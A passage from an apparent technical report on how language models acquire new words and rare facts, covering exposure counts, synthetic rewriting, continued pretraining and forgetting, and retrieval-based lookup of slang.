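The real interval could be longer. If the 200 uses come from 40 web pages that each use the word five times, the model encounters it in only about 40 steps, or once every 62,500 steps. Filters for quality and duplicates may also remove some pages.

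A person could have the same 200 encounters much closer together. A child whose friends use the word once a day hears it 200 times in less than seven months. At Frank's rate of 561,000 words a month, that is once in about 19,000 words. The model in the example encounters it once in about 37 billion words, so its encounters are roughly two million times as far apart. This difference may help explain why models are bad at defining rare new words, including the Korean ones that had few mentions in KoAGE's document collections.

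### Storage after 100 and 1,000 exposures

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can hold. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work.

They counted the stored information in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing one of 300 universities takes about 8.2 bits. Each person's details in this experiment come to about 47 bits. The place of work adds no bits because it follows from the employer.

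Models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact in a set of biographies, and about 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 100 million weights could hold roughly 4 million of these biographies.

A model can be exposed to the same fact many times in one epoch, which is a single pass through the training data. In one pass through Wikipedia, it may encounter the capital of the United States 1,000 times and the birthplace of a minor poet once. In one version of the experiment, another model wrote each biography in 40 different ways, so 1,000 exposures took 25 epochs.

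The experiment measured the most a model could store when it had a very large number of facts to learn, so the results don't mean that a model needs 1,000 exposures to learn a single fact. After 100 exposures, a model could already store half as much. The model in Raviv and colleagues' study of one child needed only about 25 exposures to learn the sound of a word, most of them through replay.

Models can store much less about rare facts when the training data also contains a lot of other text. When seven eighths of the tokens came from text without useful facts, models stored only a twentieth as much after 100 exposures to each useful fact as they did without that text. After 1,000 exposures, the amount stored fell only by a factor of 1.3. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's name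 could serve as such a marker, since it helps the model recognise which sources contain a lot of information.

Newer estimates of capacity are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites 2025 research that found about 3.6 bits per weight for memorised text, and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has more than a trillion weights. A few thousand new words would use very little of its capacity, so the main difficulty in learning them is probably that models see them too few times.

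### Rewriting a small collection of texts

A developer can increase the number of encounters by having a model write new texts about the same facts. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Stanford tested this on 265 articles and short books with a total of 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps:

1. A language model reads a text and lists the important people, places, things and ideas in it.
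2. For pairs and groups of three from this list, the model describes how they are related in the text.
3. A second model trains on all these descriptions.

A list of 30 names and ideas gives 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so a fact about one character can appear in many descriptions, each time in a different context.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens in this way, 350 times as many as the original texts contained. Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on the generated text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals without showing them to it. The training raised its score 80 percent as much as letting it consult the originals would have. Each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same number of points.

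Training on the originals alone was ineffective, and simple paraphrases soon stopped helping. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. As in some BabyLM entries, though, a stronger model generated the text, so GPT-4 Turbo's descriptions may contain conclusions that Llama 3 8B could not have reached from the originals.

### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta (2025) have a model suggest ways to learn a particular document, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a new fact to a familiar one or making up quiz questions. The model then applies each suggestion to the document, and the results become training text.

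The second step needs only a short prompt. *EVE* (2026), which describes a model for Earth observation, used Active Reading with a prompt containing the study strategy, the document, and an instruction to return only the resulting text.

Lin and colleagues compared several methods using Llama 3.1 8B. They generated about 4 billion words with each rewriting method and mixed in 10 percent ordinary pretraining text. They used two tests, one with 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia and one about companies' financial reports. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

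| Method | Wikipedia facts | Finding facts in financial reports | All financial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Repeating the documents | 16 | 18 | 10 |
| Paraphrases | 26 | 44 | 18 |
| Generated questions and answers | 48 | 44 | 17 |
| Active Reading, general | 63 | 66 | 27 |
| Active Reading, for the type of test | 66 | 61 | 25 |
| No extra training, document in the prompt | 66 | 85 | 44 |

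On Wikipedia facts, Active Reading worked as well as putting the right document in the prompt. But Llama 3.1 8B was not very good at using the documents. The 70-billion-weight version, which had also been trained to follow instructions, answered 91 percent correctly with the document in its prompt. On the financial questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning, having the document in the prompt worked much better than relying on what the model had learned from it. The Wikipedia articles were also not new to the model, since most language models train on Wikipedia.

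The model remembered each document less well when it learned more of them. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, scores on the original questions fell substantially. They solved this by making the learning rate 30 times as high, which changes the weights more at each step, and by using a much larger share of ordinary pretraining text. They needed the ordinary text because the larger changes also damaged the model's earlier abilities.

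They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, producing a trillion tokens of text. WikiExpert, the model trained on this text, has 8 billion weights but answered factual questions better than the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. A small model can therefore store many more rare facts than ordinary pretraining teaches it.

### More efficient learning or more computation

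Like replay, rewriting improves sample efficiency but requires more computation. Yang and colleagues describe their approach as a way to "convert compute into data efficiency", and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same experiment as data-efficient learning. The model still trains on hundreds of millions of synthetic tokens. Generating them also costs money, and GPT-4 Turbo had to process the source text again for each description.

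One pass through the 455 million tokens takes about 1/33,000 as much computation as pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens, but 350 times as much as one pass through the original texts. WikiExpert's trillion tokens are likewise about 170 times as long as English Wikipedia, which had 4.5 billion words in early 2024.

More computation can't explain the whole improvement, however. Lin and colleagues generated the same amount of text with each method, but the model answered 66 percent of the Wikipedia questions after training on text from Active Reading and 26 percent after training on paraphrases. The model learned more from the same number of training steps because the Active Reading text was more varied, although it still needs many encounters with each fact.

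People also remember more when they explain something in their own words or test themselves, which gave Lin and colleagues the idea for rewriting. But a student doesn't need to write hundreds of pages of notes for every page of a textbook. Rewriting makes up for how little a model learns from a single encounter, though it doesn't make each encounter more effective.

None of these experiments tested newly coined words, and rewriting could cause problems with them because the model that writes the new texts has to understand the word first. One example sentence is often not enough for that, as the KoAGE results show. If the model misunderstood a slang word and wrote hundreds of examples, training on them would reinforce the mistake. A developer would do better to start from a reliable definition and several examples from people who use the word.

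## Continued training on each new month of web text

A developer can add new words and facts to an existing model by training it further on recent text, without repeating the original training on trillions of tokens. The main risk of this continued pretraining is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier knowledge as it trains on new text.

Forgetting happens because a model uses the same weights for many purposes. Suppose a developer trains a model on a month of election news. Each training step changes the weights so that the model predicts this news better, even if the change makes it worse at chemistry. Training on chemistry text would normally correct this, but the new data may contain little chemistry. Replay corrects it by mixing earlier text into the new training data.

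Some of the damage is to the weights a model uses to choose tokens. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next and lowers the probabilities of all the others, so a token missing from the new text only becomes less likely. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that forgetting was concentrated in the output weights of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A small change to the training software prevented 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting without using any old text. This probably helps most when the new text has a very different vocabulary, such as when a developer trains a mostly English model on Korean, but a month of general web text already contains most common tokens.

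### Eleven years of monthly updates

The longest test of regular updating used 114 monthly editions of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it on each later month in order. The larger version of the experiment used 440 billion tokens in total, including those from the first month, which left about 2.9 billion for each update.

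For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on text from all the months up to its cutoff. Training all seven took 1.16 trillion tokens and 2.6 times as much computation as the updates.

They also compared learning-rate schedules. In the simplest one, the rate rose to the same peak every month and then fell. In another, the peak became lower over the years. They also varied how much of the training text was old: none, half, or enough to give every month so far an equal share. With equal shares, the newest month made up less than 1 percent of the training text by the end.

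The table shows how much higher or lower perplexity was than for a model trained from scratch on all the months up to July 2024. Lower is better.

| Method | Earlier months | Newest month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| No replay, falling peak | +6.0% | −0.2% | +16.0% |
| Half replay | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Half replay, falling peak | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
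| Equal share for every month | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| Retraining every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Without replay, the model predicted the newest month best but forgot a lot from earlier months. Making half of the training text old text prevented nearly all of this forgetting and only slightly worsened predictions of new text. When the peak learning rate was also lowered over successive months, the updated model matched retrained models on earlier months and beat them on the newest one, partly because the latest retrained model could be almost two years old. No method did well on text from months the model had not yet been trained on.

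Continued training saves compute by reusing the model's earlier training. By July 2024, the updated model had trained on twice as many tokens as the last retrained one. In a smaller version of the experiment, both approaches used the same total number of tokens. There, continued training with half old text and a peak learning rate that fell over successive months gave worse predictions than retraining, for both old and new months.

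Updating also improved general ability only slightly. On 22 standard tasks, the model averaged 48.5 after the first month and at most 50.1 after eleven years of updates, compared with 50.6 for the model trained from scratch on all months.

### Fast-changing and stable subjects

The best amount of replay depends on how quickly a subject changes. Li and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics questions, the programming site Stack Overflow, and the documentation of NumPy, a numerical computing library that dates from 1995, and PyTorch, a machine learning library that dates from 2016. The table again shows perplexity relative to the model trained on all months, here for test material from about the same time as each update.

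| Subject | No replay | Half replay | Equal share for every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |
| NumPy | +7.3% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Stack Overflow | +4.6% | +6.7% | +9.1% |
| PyTorch | −0.2% | +3.3% | +12.6% |

Old web pages explain mathematics as well as new ones do, and the earlier crawls contained more of the useful material. But pages from before 2016 can't mention PyTorch, so replaying them leaves less room for pages that do. Old pages are probably also more useful for learning grammar than for learning new slang. Because the best share of replay depends on what the model is learning, any single share is a compromise.

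A model can also forget an old crawl without forgetting the facts in it. On a test based on proper names in Wikipedia, models often did best on a given month's version years after training on that month's crawl, even without replay, apparently because later crawls repeated the same facts.

Li and colleagues did not test newly coined words separately. They used the same tokenizer throughout and suggest testing whether updating it along with the model would help as language changes.

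### Updating a model step by step

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. Their experiment illustrates the main steps of an update:

1. The developer resets the learning rate. Pretraining usually ends with a very low rate, at which a model would learn little from new text. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied how to raise it again, which it calls re-warming. Öncel and colleagues raised the rate over 500 steps and then gradually lowered it to a tenth of its peak. In TiC-LM's schedule with a constant monthly peak, the best peak was only a thirtieth of the one in the initial training.

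2. The developer mixes old and new text. Öncel and colleagues did not add old text deliberately, because 60 to 70 percent of the web addresses in their crawls had appeared in earlier ones. Some of those pages had changed, but many still contained old text, which acted as replay.

3. The developer measures the loss on old and new text to check for forgetting and learning. Factual questions are a useful additional test. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion weights trained repeatedly on updated Wikipedia pages, but its factual recall stayed close to where it had started.

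4. The developer repeats the later stages that make a model follow instructions. In these stages, the model trains on example answers and then on pairs of answers marked as better or worse. Öncel and colleagues did this with two updated models. The gains on news questions survived training on example answers, while training on pairs increased them for one model and slightly reduced them for the other.

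Repeating post-training after each update is expensive when it has many stages. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes this as infeasible and instead updates the finished model with context distillation, which trains a model to respond without a document as it would with the document in its prompt.

Commercial developers also sometimes start from an earlier model's weights. Solar Open 2 was built this way, but its further training used 12 trillion tokens, which is closer to a second pretraining than to a monthly update.

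### What the 2026 update gained and lost

Five of the six updated models did better on news from after their cutoffs. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.043 on this news and by 0.027 on older news. Each model's average on 13 general tests changed by no more than 0.01, so the updates did not cause catastrophic forgetting overall.

The averages hide many changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about newer events, one model, OLMo 2 7B, corrected 25 percent of its answers but got wrong another 13 percent that it had previously answered correctly. Öncel and colleagues estimate that, across all the settings they tried, a model lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained. Some of these changes probably came from guessing, since a model can get a true-or-false question right by chance and then get it wrong after a small change in its weights.

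It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning about particular events. The models' scores rose by 0.028 on average even on questions from pages published after the last training crawl. Öncel and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models were not just memorising articles. The crawls could not have included reports of those events, so some of the gain probably came from better background knowledge or from getting better at this kind of question.

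### Choosing which old text to replay

Devoting a fixed share of training to old text wastes time on passages the model still predicts well. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead score old and new passages together and fill each training batch with the highest-scoring ones. An old passage's score is the rise in the model's loss on it since the update began. For a new passage, the score is the difference between the model's loss and that of a copy already trained on the new subject.

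The method starts with almost all new text, because the model has not forgotten anything yet. As the model begins to forget, the method adds old text, mostly from the areas where the model is getting worse. A model with 12 billion weights, trained this way on legal text, forgot 43 percent less than with a fixed 10 percent of old text, and it learned the new material equally well. The method required extra computation to score the passages and train the specialised copy.

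*When to Review* (2026) also chooses individual examples, using a schedule based on spaced repetition, a technique people use to memorise vocabulary. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found in tests that text generated by the model itself could replace real pretraining text for replay, so a developer without the original training text may still be able to use replay.

### Sparse memory finetuning

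Another way to limit forgetting is to change only a few weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of one layer in a small model with a table of a million memory slots. The model uses only a few of them for each token. Before each training step, the software finds the slots that the model uses often for the new fact but rarely for ordinary text. It then updates only those slots, about 500 for a single fact.

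The memory model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, and its score on a separate test of older knowledge fell by 11 percent. The score fell by 89 percent with ordinary training, which changes all the weights, and by 71 percent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The memory model learned at least as many of the new facts as the models trained in the other two ways.

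Lin and colleagues paraphrased each fact many times to fill a batch of 64 examples, so the model did not learn each fact from a single sentence. The method reduces the damage that training does to old knowledge, but it still relies on paraphrases to provide enough examples.

The original method also requires a model with memory slots, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the slots to existing models and again reports little forgetting.

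### Self-adapting language models

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own training material. A model with 7 billion weights reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. A copy of the model trains on these statements and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If the answers improve, further training makes the model more likely to write similar material.

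| Training material | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL training | 39.7% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after SEAL training | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped the model answer questions. After SEAL training, the model wrote slightly better study material than the much larger GPT-4.1, but it still got more than half the questions wrong.

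SEAL does not prevent forgetting. As the model trained on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. Learning to write the material is also slow, because judging each set of statements requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

### Nested Learning

Most language models don't keep what they learn from a prompt. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose a design called Hope, in which different parts of the network update at different rates while the model processes text. The fast parts adapt to recent text, and the slow parts keep information for longer.

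One test of Hope used Kalamang and Manchu, an endangered language of China. An ordinary model could translate from either language after receiving material about it, but did much worse after receiving material about one and then the other. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned the languages in sequence and translated almost as well as the ordinary model did when it learned them separately.

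This is promising for learning several things in a row, but the test covers only two languages, and keeping a model up to date through years of web crawls is a very different task.

### Whether updates reduce the number of encounters

Continued training mostly lets a model see new text sooner, without making it learn more from each encounter. The clearest evidence is SEAL's comparison, in which training on a passage alone raised the score by less than one point. Sparse memory finetuning made it safer to train on a fact, but still used many paraphrases.

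A monthly update may also contain very few uses of a new word. With half replay, each update in TiC-LM included about 1.5 billion tokens of new text. A word that occurs 200 times in ten trillion tokens would appear an average of 0.03 times in that amount. If it were 100 times as common in recent text, it would appear about three times.

A full month of Common Crawl would provide more, since TiC-LM's filtered text came to between 100 and 500 billion tokens per month. At the higher frequency, the word would appear 200 to 1,000 times. Those uses would also be closer together than in a crawl covering many years, so the model would have less time to forget between them. But the developer would have to pay to train on all that text every month.

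Repeating a smaller collection may not be a good substitute for a larger one. Öncel and colleagues trained one model on 6 billion tokens about seven times, and it did no better on news questions than after one pass. However, only about 1 percent of the questions came from articles in the training text, so the result is weak evidence about how many times a model must see a particular fact to learn it.

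### Model-written text in new crawls

New crawls contain more and more text written by language models, which may use less new slang than people do because the models' own training ended earlier.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for errors in the software that detects such text. The share was 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English. The overall share has recently been growing by about 8 percentage points a year.

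Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. It covers only English pages, and its overall figure for July 2026 is about 10 percent, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Both studies used the detector Open Pangram, so the difference may come largely from what they counted as AI-written and how they handled the detector's errors.

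The share of AI-written text is higher among newer pages, which matter most for learning new words. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Suppose a developer trains a model on a fixed amount of recent text, in which people use a new word 30 times. If model-written pages without the word replace a third of that text, the word appears only about 20 times.

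Filtering can help, but it may also remove new usage. Visokay and colleagues found model-written text on only about 6 percent of pages on American government and university sites, compared with 30 percent of .com pages, but those official sites are unlikely to contain new slang. The filter that Öncel and colleagues used favours educational pages over entertainment, so it could have the same drawback.

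### What model-written text does in training

Some researchers warn of model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on text from the one before. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that the most severe results often come from experiments that unrealistically replace all the human text with model output, and that a gradual loss of rare words and cultural forms is more likely. A recent expression used by a small community would be especially vulnerable.

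The effect also depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that mixing human text with web pages reworded by a model could considerably speed up training. Textbook-style material written by a model worsened predictions of other kinds of text, especially when training data was limited. These experiments covered only one round of training on model-written text, so they can't show what happens over many updates.

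Neither work measured how well models learned new words. A developer could therefore see good average scores while the model got worse at understanding new usage.

### How models change human usage

People also seem to pick up words from models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) reports a similar rise in more than a million hours of speech.

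The evidence from unscripted speech is weaker. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate increase in some of these words in podcast conversations, but no significant increase in "delve". The words may have been spreading before ChatGPT, in which case models would be amplifying a trend that people had started. Researchers can't observe how people would have spoken without ChatGPT, so they can't be sure of the cause.

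In writing, the change comes partly from people using the models directly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. An increase in "delve" in PubMed abstracts therefore does not necessarily mean that scientists have changed how they write without a model.

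Words that people borrow from models should also be easy for later models to learn, because they are common in model-written text. New expressions that spread mainly in private conversation are harder to learn, because even a monthly crawl may contain almost no examples of them.

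## Looking up new usage with search and retrieval

A chatbot can also handle a new word without further training by looking it up when a user asks about it. In retrieval augmentation, software searches the web or a text collection and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. The model then uses this text through in-context learning.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose teenagers start using the invented word "flonk" for things so old-fashioned that they are cool again. A father asks a chatbot, "My daughter's friend says my old car is totally flonk. Should I be offended?"

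1. The model writes a query. Instead of an answer, it outputs a search request such as "flonk slang meaning". Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found that almost all such queries had fewer than about 15 words, while nearly 80 percent of users' prompts had more than 20.

2. The search engine finds candidate passages. A keyword search looks for pages that contain "flonk". Many systems also use an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists. The software multiplies the query's numbers by a passage's numbers, position by position, and adds up the results. If the query is (0.9, 0.1), a passage with (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and one with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. Real lists are much longer.

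3. A ranking model sorts the candidates again. It processes the query together with each passage, which is slower but usually more accurate. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, cut 128 passages down to 8 in this way.

4. The software adds the best passages to the prompt. One might be a forum post explaining that "flonk" means "so dated it's cool".

5. The model answers from the prompt. It can now tell the father that the remark was probably a compliment.

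The model can also search several times before it answers. In the real conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, the median number of queries per search-assisted answer ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok.

### From FreshLLMs to current chatbots

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how much search results help models answer questions. Some of the questions had answers that change within a year, such as which game most recently won a certain award. In April 2023, GPT-4, with a training cutoff in 2021, answered 28.6 percent of 500 questions correctly from memory and 75.6 percent with Google results in its prompt.

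The scoring was strict, so one outdated or invented detail made an answer count as wrong. When only the main answer had to be correct, the gain was smaller, from 46.4 to 77.8 percent. GPT-4 also did better with more search results, scoring 61.4 percent with one result per question and 77.6 percent with fifteen. Putting the newest results last worked slightly better than a random order.

In that experiment, the researchers' software ran a search for every question. In current chatbots, the model usually determines whether to search, so a test also has to measure whether it searches. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge. On the news questions, GPT-5 mini scored 37 percent without search and 83 percent with it. It used search on about nine in ten news questions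 but almost never on general-knowledge questions.

Mistral Small, by contrast, used search on only 39 of 191 news questions. It answered 38 of those 39 correctly, but its overall score rose only from 39 to 42 percent. Part of the difference may come from the instructions. Mistral Small was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts, while GPT-5 mini did not receive this instruction because of a software error. Grok 4 Fast did receive it and still used search on about nine in ten news questions.

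Amani and colleagues tested newer models with 1,000 prompts from real users. The table shows how often each model searched and how an automated judge rated the factual accuracy of its answers, on a scale up to 5. The ratings cover only prompts where the model searched.

| Model | Prompts with a search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
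| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Search improved accuracy for three of the four models. Claude searched most often and became slightly less accurate, although its answers were more complete. It may have searched for many things it could already answer. Because each model searched on different prompts, the ratings do not show which model is best.

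### Retrieval compared with training

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieval with further training, using 910 questions about American events from August to November 2023. The models had not been trained on any news from those months. Mistral 7B scored 48.1 percent on its own and 87.5 percent with retrieval. Training on the relevant Wikipedia articles raised its score only to 50.4 percent, and adding ten paraphrases of each passage raised it to 58.8 percent.

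The test suited retrieval because GPT-4 wrote the questions from passages in the collection that the software searched. In ordinary use, a search may find no page with the answer.

A larger comparison, *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), used more than 10,000 questions that required models to combine several facts about events in 2024. Three older models with about 7 billion weights each scored 28 to 33 percent unaided, 32 to 39 percent after training on articles about the events, and 65 to 75 percent with retrieval. They scored highest, at 81 to 88 percent, after training on questions and answers about the same events. Different language models wrote the training and test questions, but both used the same passages, so some training questions may have been very similar to test questions.

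Han and colleagues made a stronger case for training. They turned each collection of documents into up to 700 million tokens of new text, half questions with explained answers and half rewritten documents. They rewrote the documents using Active Reading and asked the model to focus each new document on a particular question. They then compared models trained on this text with models that used retrieval without this training. The percentages show the share of answers that were correct.

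| Documents | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Stories | Qwen3 8B | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| Medical records | Qwen3 8B | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Financial reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Financial reports | Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Training narrowly beat retrieval in five of the six cases, and using both was always best. Some of the gain came from practice at answering questions, since even questions about the medical records improved results on the stories. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Mistral 7B scored 83.0 percent with both paraphrase training and retrieval, less than with retrieval alone. So training can improve a system that uses retrieval, but the result depends on how developers train it.

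None of these comparisons covered slang. They measure how well models answer factual questions, which is only part of learning to use a word.

### Retrieval systems for slang

A few researchers have built retrieval systems for slang. For *SLANG-GraphRAG*, Wuraola, Marciniak and Dethlefs (2026) compiled a dictionary of about 240 Nigerian and British slang terms. When a tweet contains one of them, the software adds the term's meaning and country to the prompt. For "abeg", it adds that the word is Nigerian slang for "please". The model then classifies the tweet's emotion, such as joy or anger.

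The researchers tested the system on 397 Nigerian and 120 British tweets about climate change. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.2 3B, which gained the most.

| Added to the prompt | Nigerian tweets | British tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 61% |
| Dictionary information as plain text | 54% | 57% |
| Meaning from the linked dictionary | 55% | 58% |
| Meaning and country | 59% | 57% |

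The dictionary helped with Nigerian slang but not with British slang, which was probably more common in the model's training text. The fall on British tweets was only about five tweets and could be due to chance. Identifying a tweet's emotion is also an indirect test of whether a model understands a word, and even the Nigerian volunteers who labelled the tweets often disagreed about the emotion.

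Matching words against a dictionary is unreliable when a slang word also has an ordinary meaning. British speakers can use "sick" as praise, and "oyo" can mean "on your own" or refer to a Nigerian state. Wuraola and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and excluded tweets where the slang meaning was unclear, but a chatbot would have to handle such messages.

*From Utterances to Networks* (2026) describes a system that gives a model the slang glossary of one community on Reddit, a discussion site, together with a post and its context. The model lists only the terms that the post uses in their slang sense. *PunGraph* (2026) takes a related approach to puns, retrieving possible words and meanings from a network of linked terms.

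### Where lookup can fail

A word may be too new for anyone to have explained it. Wuraola and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionary can miss emerging slang and that extending it to another dialect takes substantial work. Web search covers far more and clearly helped in the KoAGE test by Kim and colleagues, but no study seems to have tested it on words that nobody has explained online. Search may also miss an explanation on a small forum, since Amani and colleagues found that chatbots' search tools return few results and favour certain sites.

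The embedding model may also have been trained before the word appeared. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) argues that such models gradually become less suited to new queries and documents because their training has ended. A keyword search can still find "flonk" by its spelling. A new meaning of an old word is harder to find, since a search for "let him cook" may return recipes.

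There seems to be no direct test of this problem with new words. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared search systems on two versions of a collection of software documentation and found that the systems' ranking hardly changed, which is some evidence against a general decline. But documentation uses fixed technical names, and code removed from one project often survived in another, so the result may not apply to slang.

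A model may also answer from memory when it should search. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) notes that partial knowledge can be enough for a model to give a confident wrong answer. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that the wording of the question matters too. They scored models from −1 to 1, rewarding them for searching and answering correctly and penalising them for not searching. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on news questions with a clue such as a year or the word "recent", but less than 0.6 on those without one. Someone who asks what "let him cook" means would usually give no such clue. The study did not include slang, so the size of the problem for slang questions is unknown.

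A model may keep using a word's old meaning even when the search finds the right one. *FineTuneBench* (2024) cites research showing that models do not reliably follow retrieved text that conflicts with their training. Search did raise GPT-4's score on fast-changing facts from 12 to 59 percent in a test by Vu and colleagues. But without search, GPT-4 had refused to answer 60 percent of those questions, so it often had no old answer to override. Neither result comes from tests of words with new meanings.

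A definition also leaves out much of what a speaker needs to use a word naturally, such as who says it and when it sounds forced. Wu and Sun found that slang entries from a human-written dictionary were more informative training material for a Llama model than entries written by GPT-4o. This suggests that real speakers' examples contain something GPT-4o's lack, but GPT-4o wrote its entries without looking the words up. No one seems to have asked speakers to judge how naturally a model uses slang after a search.

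### Cost, speed and persistence

A model with retrieval can look up a new word as soon as a page about it enters the search index. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025) describes keeping an index current as far cheaper and faster than retraining or fine-tuning a large model. A developer can also easily correct a wrong definition in a dictionary that the model searches, but would have to train the model further to correct it in the weights.

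Training takes more computation at the start, but retrieval adds computation to each answer. Han and colleagues estimate that their largest run took 1.3 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, or 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at its full rated speed. About three quarters of this went into writing the training text. If retrieval adds 4,000 tokens to a prompt, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 6.4 × 10^13 extra operations. The training run therefore takes about as much computation as retrieval adds over two million questions, not counting the search itself, which also delays each answer.

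With retrieval, a model also has to look the word up again in each new conversation, whereas the effect of training lasts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to add a new word permanently with very little change to the model. They add the word as a new token and train only the list of numbers that represents it. The method worked for words for concepts such as flattery or a certain text length. It could perhaps also teach slang, but they used it mainly to control how models respond.

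### Whether models still need to learn new words

One view is that models don't need to learn new usage if they can look it up. Slang changes quickly, and a model with search can explain many new words without waiting for an update. Once a word becomes common, later models will probably learn it in pretraining, so lookup only has to cover the months before then. The evidence mostly supports this view for users who ask what a word means, provided someone has explained the word online.

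The opposing view is that lookup is only a substitute for learning. *From Memorization to Absorption* argues that retrieved facts stay outside the model's weights, so the model can't fully combine them with what it has already learned. It also describes failing to recognise when a search is needed as an inherent limitation of retrieval. This second claim is too strong, because a developer can make the software search for every question, as Vu and colleagues did, although this makes answers slower and more expensive.

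The argument for learning is stronger when nobody asks about a word directly. A system that checks children's messages for bullying would have to look up every phrase that might have a new meaning, including ordinary ones such as "let him cook", whereas a person who has learned the phrase recognises it without looking it up. Han and colleagues also found that their trained models used retrieved passages better than untrained ones in all six cases, so training can help even when retrieval is available.
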